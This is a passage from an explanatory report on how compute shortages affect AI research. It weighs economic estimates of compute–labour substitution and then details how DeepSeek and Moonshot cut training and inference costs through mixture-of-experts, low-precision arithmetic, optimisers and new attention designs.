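The second laboratory does less research in total at every value of σ, but it can still do more research on efficiency if the shortage changes what its people work on. Suppose the first laboratory devotes 10% of its research to efficiency and the second devotes 40%. The first then does 0.10 units of efficiency research. With σ = 2, the second does more than that, at 0.43 × 0.4 = 0.17 units, but with σ = 0.5 it does less, at 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.07.

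A shortage of computing power could lead to better methods if researchers respond by thinking harder about which experiments to run and testing ideas on small models first. But it could also hold research back, because many ideas eventually need a large, expensive test that careful thought cannot replace.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could keep improving AI without more chips, but a laboratory that cannot buy chips faces the same constraint. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest combination of staff and compute. In that case

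ln(*K*/*L*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

where *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1. If they use four times as much, σ is 2.

This calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. In a second version, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

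Both results come from companies spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The first version uses the price of a single operation, which fell sharply relative to wages. When companies shift their spending towards an input as it gets cheaper, they are using it to replace the other input, so compute and labour appear to be substitutes. The second version uses the price of a test at frontier size, which rose because frontier models grew faster than operations got cheaper. If an operation costs half as much and a frontier model needs ten times as many, the test costs five times as much. Companies therefore spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

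The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If a test at one-thousandth of the frontier size predicts the result at full size, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include this fraction in their second version but treat it as constant. A laboratory short of compute could run a larger number of useful experiments without more chips if it learned to predict from smaller and smaller tests.

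Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Both are based on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. There were no direct figures for research compute, so both rely on the assumption, drawn from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in the same year implies nine times as much for experiments and other development work as for final training runs. A wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes.

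The first result is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowered σ to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Theorists have not settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research from October, leaves to future work the question of whether experimental compute is a bottleneck.

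### How much compute past innovations needed

Another approach is to estimate how much compute researchers used to develop the methods that developers now rely on. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) identified 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. All concern pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. From the paper that introduced each innovation, he estimated the total number of operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

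Some of the most important ideas in AI needed little computing power. The experiments behind the transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all current language models build on, took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 chip could in principle do the same amount of computation in about eleven hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Several of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Because the result is mathematically identical, their inventors did not have to train a whole model to check its quality. But they sometimes needed many chips for a short time. One example is ZeRO, which saves memory during training by splitting a model's parameters and the values used to adjust them among chips, instead of storing a full copy on each. It used hardware with a combined speed of about fifty H100s.

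Compute requirements are rising quickly. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so falling prices don't fully explain the increase in compute use.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a strict limit on compute. A cap at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. A cap of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

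If the trends continue to 2028, however, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among innovations that use more than a negligible amount of compute will need 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek has far more hardware than that. Princeton's cluster of 300 H100s would be too small, so rising requirements could hold back university research well before they hold back the leading Chinese laboratories.

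The estimates cover only published experiments and leave out failed ones, which are central to RAND's argument that a shortage of compute slows research. If nine attempts of the same size failed for every one that worked, the true compute requirement would be ten times as high, or about two and a half years of growth at the current rate. The estimates also often leave out later tests on large models, which a developer would want to see before risking an expensive training run on a new idea. They don't cover the secret methods of companies like OpenAI and Google, or the later stages of training that produce reasoning models like R1.

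Researchers could probably manage with less compute than they used, because the scientists in the sample had no strict limit. Barnett notes that under one, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and choose different problems. His figures therefore describe what researchers used when leading laboratories had relatively plentiful compute, not the minimum they needed.

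The count also gives every innovation equal weight. Losing half of the innovations could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress, depending on which ones were lost.

### Methods that pay off only in large models

A laboratory with little compute may be most likely to miss the most valuable methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which help about equally at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help large models a great deal but do little for small models or even harm them. It compares innovations by their compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new method needs for the same result.

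Researchers first used published papers to estimate the gains in training efficiency from different methods. They then tested four of them, along with FlashAttention, a faster implementation of attention, on small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Classification | Gain estimated from papers | Gain measured at 50 million parameters | Gain measured at 110 million parameters |
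|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps the numbers inside a model in a steady range) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding (encodes the order of tokens) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory in inference) | Dependent | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some of the earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
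| Mixture of experts (uses a small part of the model for each token) | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on chips cannot stop progress, because some methods help even the smallest developers. But their estimates from papers suggest that the biggest advances depend on scale. A laboratory that could only run the 50-million-parameter test would have found that sparse attention roughly doubled the computing power needed for training, and might have abandoned the method.

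The experiments only weakly support the classification, though. Both models are tiny by current standards, and neither of the compute-dependent methods tested produced a gain above 1 at either size. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank as the model grew. Layer normalisation, rotary position embedding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model and 1.80 in the larger one. Some results for the larger model also contradict each other. Sparse attention ended with a lower error than the baseline, which should mean a gain above 1 by the paper's definition, but the paper reports a gain of 0.96.

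Even if the best past methods depended on scale, future ones might not. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possibility in an appendix. Researchers commonly assume that a model's capability is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, so doubling *A* doubles *C* at any scale. In an extreme alternative, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. If *A* and *T* are both 10, both formulas give 100. If *A* doubles to 20 while *T* stays at 10, the first gives 200 and the second still gives 100.

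Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many past gains grow with scale suggests that the second formula is partly right. But the appendix offers another explanation. Compute has grown so fast that researchers had good reason to look for methods suited to large training runs. If they had expected a long shortage, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They might instead have developed methods that got more and more out of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

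This hypothesis applies Hicks's argument to the scale of training and has not yet been tested directly. It also depends on how long people expect a shortage to last. A Chinese laboratory that expects better chips in two years has good reason to prepare for large training runs now, especially if it can learn from American work on large models. After two years of export controls, DeepSeek built V3 as a mixture of experts, a design that Sanderson and colleagues consider most useful in very large models.

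## How can a model be trained with less compute?

V3's mixture of experts was one of several economies that DeepSeek combined, and each reduced a different part of the cost. A simple rule helps to tell them apart. Training a language model takes about

FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters that work on each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The rule ignores part of the work of attention, the component that relates each token to earlier ones, so it gives too low a figure when the texts are very long.

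DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Its training therefore took about 6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

The number of chip-hours needed also depends on how fast the chips perform those operations. V3's pretraining took 2.664 million H800 hours, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, roughly a third of its top speed with 16-bit numbers. A developer can save compute by lowering *N* or *D*, and save chip-hours by making the arithmetic faster or leaving the chips idle less often.

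### Mixture of experts

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A conventional "dense" model uses all of this network's parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, the layer instead has many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

Most layers of V3 have 256 routed experts, plus one shared expert that works on every token. For each token, the router scores all 256 and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), so a token uses about 0.4 billion of the 11.3 billion expert parameters in a layer. Experts hold more than 95% of the model's parameters.

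Training V3 would have taken 18 times as many operations if it had used all 671 billion parameters on every token. But a dense model of that size would also have performed better than V3, so the saving at equal performance is smaller, closer to the 7- to 11-fold gain that Sanderson and colleagues estimated.

The design saves calculation but not memory. The cluster has to store all 671 billion parameters even though each token uses only 37 billion, so a laboratory with very few chips may be unable to train such a model.

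The router can also overuse a few experts. If some experts do slightly better early on, the router sends them more tokens, they learn more from those tokens, and the router then sends them even more. The remaining experts stop learning. An uneven load also wastes time, because the experts are spread across different chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

Developers used to prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective. A large penalty makes the model worse because it competes with the aim of predicting text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains that DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underloaded ones by the same fixed amount. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, and the original scores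 still determine how much each expert's output counts.

Fixed adjustments work less well when there are more experts. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 routed experts and uses 16 of them for each token. With so many, fixed adjustments either overshoot or correct an imbalance too slowly, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Moonshot therefore calculates each expert's bias directly from the scores in a whole batch of text. If each expert should receive 1,000 tokens, the software finds the bias at which 1,000 tokens would have picked that expert and applies it in the next training step.

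### Smaller numbers

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory those numbers take up. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values, so every calculation involves more rounding.

Extreme values make the rounding much worse. Before converting a group of numbers to 8 bits, the software scales them so that the largest fits into the format's range. If one number is far larger than the rest, the scaling makes the others tiny, and many round to zero. Standard practice was one scale for a whole table of numbers. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 intermediate results and for every block of 128 × 128 parameters, so an extreme value affects only its own group.

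Errors also build up when a chip adds thousands of products together. The H800's fast matrix units keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. After every 128 products, V3's software therefore moves the partial total to other units on the chip, which add the partial totals together with 32 bits.

DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and attention, at higher precision. It also kept a high-precision master copy of the parameters, because a single training step changes most parameters so little that 8-bit rounding would often erase the change.

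To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. The prediction error differed by less than 0.25%, which is within the normal variation between training runs. The comparison is only indirect evidence about V3, which is much larger, but V3's training was stable and the finished model performed well.

Developers have since begun to use 4-bit numbers, mostly at the end of training. During post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant, DeepSeek rounded the expert parameters of its next major model to 4 bits so that the model could adapt to the loss of precision. The training calculations still used 8 bits. Current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek notes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so the main benefit for now is lower memory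 use. Researchers are actively studying 4-bit pretraining. They are also still refining 8-bit training, as in *Delta-Matching* (2026).

### Calculating while data travels

V3 is far too large for one chip, so DeepSeek split the model's layers into a 16-stage pipeline and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. In every layer, a token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts, and the results have to travel back.

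This made the H800's slow connections a serious problem. According to DeepSeek, the links between chips in the same server carried 160 gigabytes per second, and the network between servers carried only 50. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating, so an hour of calculation could have taken two hours.

DeepSeek's solution, an algorithm called DualPipe, lets a chip calculate with one batch of text while another batch's data is in transit. One batch is moving forward through the layers to produce predictions, while the other is moving backward to work out how the parameters should change. DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the time that chips are idle. But each chip has to reserve some of its processing units for moving data, and the cluster has to store two copies of the parameters.

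DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. The router could send each token to experts in at most four servers. Each token's data crossed the slow network once for each server, and faster links inside each server then passed it to the right chips. To save memory, the software recalculated some intermediate results when it needed them instead of storing them. This freed enough memory for DeepSeek to avoid splitting individual matrices between chips, a common technique that requires a lot of communication.

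All of this changes only the number of chip-hours, not the number of FLOP. DualPipe can also help well-equipped laboratories, because data in an H100 cluster still has to cross the slower network between servers.

For V4, DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups. The chip starts calculating for one group as soon as its data arrives, while the data for the next is still on its way. In inference tests, this was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast when quick replies mattered most.

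DeepSeek also worked out how fast the connections need to be. If a chip performs *C* operations per second and its connection carries *B* bytes per second, communication can hide completely behind calculation when

*C*/*B* ≤ operations per token ÷ bytes per token.

In V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, each token sent to an expert requires 3*h* bytes of communication and 6*hd* operations, where *h* is the width of the token's data and *d* is the width of the expert. That is 2*d* operations per byte, or 6,144, since *d* is 3,072. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second therefore needs a connection of about 163 gigabytes per second, and a faster one would add little. DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for this balance instead of making connections ever faster. Controls that slow a chip's connections would have little effect on this part of the work if the speed stayed above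 that threshold.

Sending less data also reduces the waiting. K3's routed experts receive a compressed version of each token's data, with 3,584 numbers instead of 7,168, which roughly halves the traffic.

### Better optimisers

The optimiser is the rule that turns a model's prediction errors into changes to its parameters. A better optimiser lets the model reach the same performance after fewer tokens, which lowers *D*. If a developer needs 12 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, training takes a fifth less compute.

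The standard optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, based on its own recent history. Muon, introduced in 2024, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together. A proposed change to a matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in most others. Muon makes the change about equally strong in every direction, so the model also learns from the weak ones. Mathematically, it replaces the proposed change *M* = *U*Σ*V*<sup>T</sup>, where Σ contains the strengths, with *UV*<sup>T</sup>.

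Calculating this exactly would be slow, so DeepSeek approximates it with ten rounds of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly. In each of the last two rounds, a strength *s* becomes 2*s* − 1.5*s*<sup>3</sup> + 0.5*s*<sup>5</sup>, so a strength of 0.8 becomes 0.996 after one round. Muon needs the whole matrix at once, but memory-saving methods like ZeRO normally split matrices between chips. DeepSeek rearranged the matrices so that each stays on one chip, which typically takes less than 10% more memory.

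Muon can also make training unstable. In one of Moonshot's mid-sized tests, the scores that attention uses to compare tokens rose above 1,000, according to a Chinese-language commentary, *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot's version, MuonClip, shrinks the parameters that produce these scores whenever the scores pass a threshold, which was 100 for its K2 model. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot then trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its error. For K3, the company applied Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention. DeepSeek adopted Muon for most of V4 because it made training faster and more stable. DeepSeek limited attention scores by normalising the values that produce them.

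V4's prediction error still jumped repeatedly during training, and going back to an earlier saved version didn't stop the jumps from recurring. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One remedy was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, which kept the router and the rest of the model from driving each other to extremes. This slows training by about 20%, so the software switches it on only after a jump and later switches it off. The other was to cap extreme values inside the experts. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either method works.

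Stable training also saves compute, because a run that fails after six weeks wastes six weeks of compute. A laboratory with few chips has the least compute to spare for starting again.

### Better use of text

Developers can also get more out of each token by training on better text. For V4, DeepSeek removed automatically generated and templated web pages and favoured long documents such as scientific papers. For K2, Moonshot had another model rephrase high-quality texts, because repeating the same text many times leads a model to memorise it. Rephrasing also takes compute, which 6*ND* does not include.

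DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict one additional token beyond the next one, which gave the model more to learn from at each position. The component that makes this extra prediction isn't needed after training. With V4, DeepSeek started on passages of about 4,000 tokens and increased the length in stages to a million. Attention takes more compute as passages get longer, so this left the most compute-intensive training until the end.

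### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek multiplied the chip-hours for V3's final training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data, which could easily have cost more than the final run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for the share of OpenAI's research and development compute that went to final training runs in 2024. If DeepSeek's share was the same, its research and development compute would have cost about $56 million in total.

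The calculation also leaves out staff and the purchase of chips. DeepSeek used its own cluster, and the rental price covers only the roughly eight weeks that V3 used it. Amodei's figure of about $1 billion for 50,000 chips works out to about $20,000 each. At that price, 2,048 H800s would have cost about $41 million, not counting servers, networks and a building.

The $5.6 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating V3's training on rented chips, for someone who already had the data, the software and the right settings. A fair comparison would be with the cost of the final training run of a similar American model. Many people instead compared it with the entire budgets of US laboratories, which also cover salaries, failed experiments and buildings.

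### Training in 2026

According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek released V4-Pro and a smaller model, V4-Flash, on 23 April 2026. Both are mixture-of-experts models and use new forms of attention that greatly reduce the compute needed to process long texts. Moonshot released K3 in July. The pretraining compute figures in the table are estimates from the formula 6*ND*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
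|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 8 of 384 | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 6 of 256 | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 6 of 384 | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
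| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | Not in the launch announcement | No estimate |

V4-Flash is the clearest example of a model trained with less compute. Its pretraining took about a quarter less compute than V3's, despite using more than twice as many tokens, because it uses fewer parameters per token. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests before post-training, it beat V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek attributes this to better design, data and training methods.

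By contrast, V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3. If DeepSeek had trained it as efficiently on H800s as it trained V3, pretraining would have taken about 7.9 million GPU hours and cost about $16 million at the same rental price. These figures are only illustrative, since different chips or lower precision would change them.

DeepSeek also widened the path that carries the signal from one layer of V4 to the next. An earlier version of this idea often made training unstable in models with many layers, because the signal could grow at each layer. DeepSeek solved this by mixing the signals with a matrix that has no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1, which can redistribute the signal but can't amplify it. The change made the model better but slowed training, adding 6.7% to the time of each overlapped pipeline stage.

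### Training on Huawei chips

If Chinese laboratories could train their models on Huawei's chips, they would depend less on Nvidia and on US export policy. V4 offers some evidence that they are moving in that direction. DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping communication and calculation on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, though it published only the Nvidia version of the software. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei documented support for V4 from the day of its release, but only for inference.

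The newsletter article *DeepSeek V4* notes that DeepSeek's paper on the model does not say which chips the company used for pretraining, and concludes that they were almost certainly Nvidia's. It infers this from the maturity of Nvidia's software, not from direct evidence.

Other developers have used Huawei chips for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes adjusting all the parameters of V4 models in post-training on an Ascend SuperPOD, a cluster of closely connected Huawei chips. Post-training is more demanding than running a finished model, but usually much less demanding than pretraining. It accounted for only 0.2% of the chip-hours used to train V3. The share is probably higher for V4, since DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and then combined their abilities in one. Even so, post-training V4 on Huawei chips does not show that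 the chips could pretrain it at a reasonable cost.

### Using the savings to build larger models

Moonshot estimates in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3's design, data and training methods together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into performance. The company could have matched K2's performance with about 40% of the compute. Instead it increased the number of active parameters from 32 billion to 104 billion. With the same number of training tokens, K3 would have needed about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, over three times as much as K2.

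This was a deliberate choice. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts Moonshot's argument that developers of open-weight models have improved post-training and inference quickly but have done little to scale up pretraining, and that they will keep falling further behind the best closed models unless they scale it up. V4-Pro's designers put more emphasis on reducing the compute needed to process long texts, and K3 has more than twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro. But V4-Pro is also larger than V3, so both companies have used better methods partly to build bigger models, much as Amodei said US companies do.

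AI models now help find some of these savings. In its launch announcement for Kimi K3, Moonshot said that late in the model's development, an early version did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. Skilled engineers' time may therefore limit this kind of work less. Despite K3's efficiency, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers soon after the launch because it was short of compute.

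## How can a model be served to users with less compute?

Training accounts for only part of the compute that developers need, and they have worked just as hard to make inference more efficient. Most of their methods save memory, because memory usually limits inference more than arithmetic does.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

A model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the prompt. All its tokens are available from the start, so the chips can work on thousands of them at once, as in training. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its reply one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the parameters again for each token.

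V3 is too big for one chip, but suppose it ran on a single chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and reads 4 terabytes per second from memory. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which take up 37 gigabytes at one byte each. Reading them from memory would take 9.3 milliseconds, but the 74 billion operations for each token would take only 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data.

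Providers reduce the waiting by batching, which means producing the next token for many users at once, so the chips fetch the parameters only once for the whole batch. A mixture of experts needs especially large batches because different users' tokens go to different experts. Each token uses 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer of V3, so an expert receives on average one token in 32. To give every expert 256 tokens at a time, a provider needs about 8,200 users waiting for a token at once. DeepSeek's batches were usually no larger than 256 tokens per expert, and memory access was still the bottleneck, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

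A low cost per token therefore depends on having many customers. A university could run V3 for fifty people, but it would pay far more per token than DeepSeek does. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, mentions software that runs all of V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a single consumer graphics chip.

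Batching does not help with the other data the chips have to fetch, because this data is different for each conversation. When a model processes a new token, attention compares it with each earlier token's key, which is a list of numbers, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the tokens' values, which are also lists of numbers. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in the conversation's KV cache instead of recalculating them. The cache grows with every token. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system for AI servers, notes that large inference systems reserve most of their chips' memory for these caches.

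### Latent attention

In ordinary attention, every head in every layer stores its own key and value for each token. The cache therefore needs

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

V3 has 61 layers and 128 heads, with 128 numbers per head. At two bytes a number, ordinary attention would need 2 × 61 × 128 × 128 × 2 = 3,997,696 bytes, or about 4 megabytes, for each token. For a single user, a text of 128,000 tokens, the length of a long book, would take up 512 gigabytes, more than six H100s can hold.

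DeepSeek's latent attention instead stores one list of 512 numbers per layer for each token, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values of all 128 heads. The model learns this compression during training. Another 64 numbers per layer carry information about the token's position. The cache then takes up (512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, about 57 times less than with ordinary attention. Latent attention needs extra arithmetic, but the chips have unused capacity for it during decoding. DeepSeek found that the model performed about as well as with ordinary attention.

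The 57-fold saving exaggerates DeepSeek's lead, because other developers had already replaced ordinary attention. Many used grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Zhao and colleagues found that V3's cache was 4.7 times smaller than that of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 7.3 times smaller than that of Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, both of which use this method.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
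|---|---|---|
| V3's dimensions with ordinary attention | 3,997,696 bytes | 512 GB |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 516,096 bytes | 66 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 327,680 bytes | 42 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 bytes | 9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 890 bytes | 0.1 GB |

A smaller cache also allows larger batches. In a large batch, the chips fetch nearly all of V3's 671 gigabytes of parameters for each new token. With ordinary attention, the users' caches would reach the same size at about 168 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Latent attention raises that to about 9,500 conversations. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates when reading the cache overtakes reading the parameters on several Nvidia and AMD chips.

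### Sparse attention

Latent attention makes each cache entry smaller, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. If a text has *L* tokens, the total computation for attention grows with *L*<sup>2</sup>, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much computation for attention.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a way to skip most of these comparisons. A small component called an indexer first gives every earlier token *s* a rough score for its relevance to the current token *t*:

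*I*<sub>*t,s*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*t,j*</sub> × max(0, *q*<sub>*t,j*</sub> · *k*<sub>*s*</sub>).

Here *k* is a short key for the earlier token, and each *q* is a query from the current token. The product *q* · *k* is large when the two match, and the weights *w* determine how much each query counts. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, it skips more than 98% of the earlier tokens.

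The compute for the main attention now grows with *L* × 2,048 instead of *L*<sup>2</sup>. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, so its compute grows with *L*<sup>2</sup>, but each comparison takes little compute because the indexer has few heads and uses 8-bit numbers. The method does not shrink the cache, because any earlier token may be used later.

DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. It first trained the indexer alone, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which earlier tokens full attention would weight most heavily. It then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, with attention limited to the tokens the indexer selected. That is about 6% as many tokens as V3's pretraining used, so even a retrofit takes substantial compute.

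Skipping tokens could make a model overlook an important detail in a long document. DeepSeek compared an experimental version of V3.2 with V3.1-Terminus and found no substantial loss on short or long texts. Users who compared anonymous answers on the ChatbotArena website rated the two about equally. In independent tests on long texts that DeepSeek had not seen, the experimental version scored four points higher on one benchmark and did consistently better on another. These results are good evidence that the finished model is no worse, but they don't isolate the effect of sparse attention, because the additional training may have made up for a small loss.

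### Linear attention

Linear attention avoids a growing cache altogether. The model summarises everything it has read in a table of fixed size and updates the table after each token. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, does this in three steps. If *S* is the table and the new token has key *k* and value *v*, the software

1. multiplies each row of *S* by a number between 0 and 1, so that old information fades;
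2. looks up the value that the table currently gives for the key, *v*′ = *S*<sup>T</sup>*k*;
3. corrects the table by adding β*k*(*v* − *v*′)<sup>T</sup>, where β sets the strength of the correction.

If β is 1 and *k* has length 1, looking up *k* again right after the update returns exactly *v*. The software corrects only the difference between the stored value and *v*, so a familiar fact changes the table very little. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's language model, explains that each row fades at its own rate, so the model can keep some kinds of information longer than others.

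A table of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) notes that purely linear models are worse at finding specific information in long texts, but improve steeply once a few layers use full attention. Moonshot therefore uses three linear layers for every layer of full latent attention. Only a quarter of the layers then need a growing cache, so the design saves at most 75% of cache memory.

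*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this design on a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of which are used for each token. With the same training recipe, it outperformed a model with latent attention in every layer on all the tasks tested. It also produced up to six times as many tokens per second with a text of one million tokens. Using the same recipe makes this a cleaner test of quality than DeepSeek's, but the model was small and Moonshot ran the test itself.

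Later work supports the method but doesn't fully settle the question of quality. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with nearly sixty times as many parameters. K3's strong performance shows that the design works at that size, but it doesn't show how well K3 would have performed with full attention. The AliceAI developers compared Kimi Delta Attention with an earlier linear method in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and they adopted it with the same three-to-one ratio.

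| Type of attention | Cache after *L* tokens | Work to add the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Grows with *L* | Grows with *L* |
| Latent | Grows with *L*, but about 57 times smaller at V3's dimensions | Grows with *L* |
| Sparse (V3.2) | Grows with *L* | Full attention to 2,048 tokens, plus a quick score for all *L* |
| Linear layers (Kimi) | Constant | Constant |

### DeepSeek's models in 2026

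V4 shrinks the cache by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some of its layers merge several entries into one and then select the most relevant merged entries, much as V3.2 does. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and use all of the merged entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because these usually matter most for predicting the next word.

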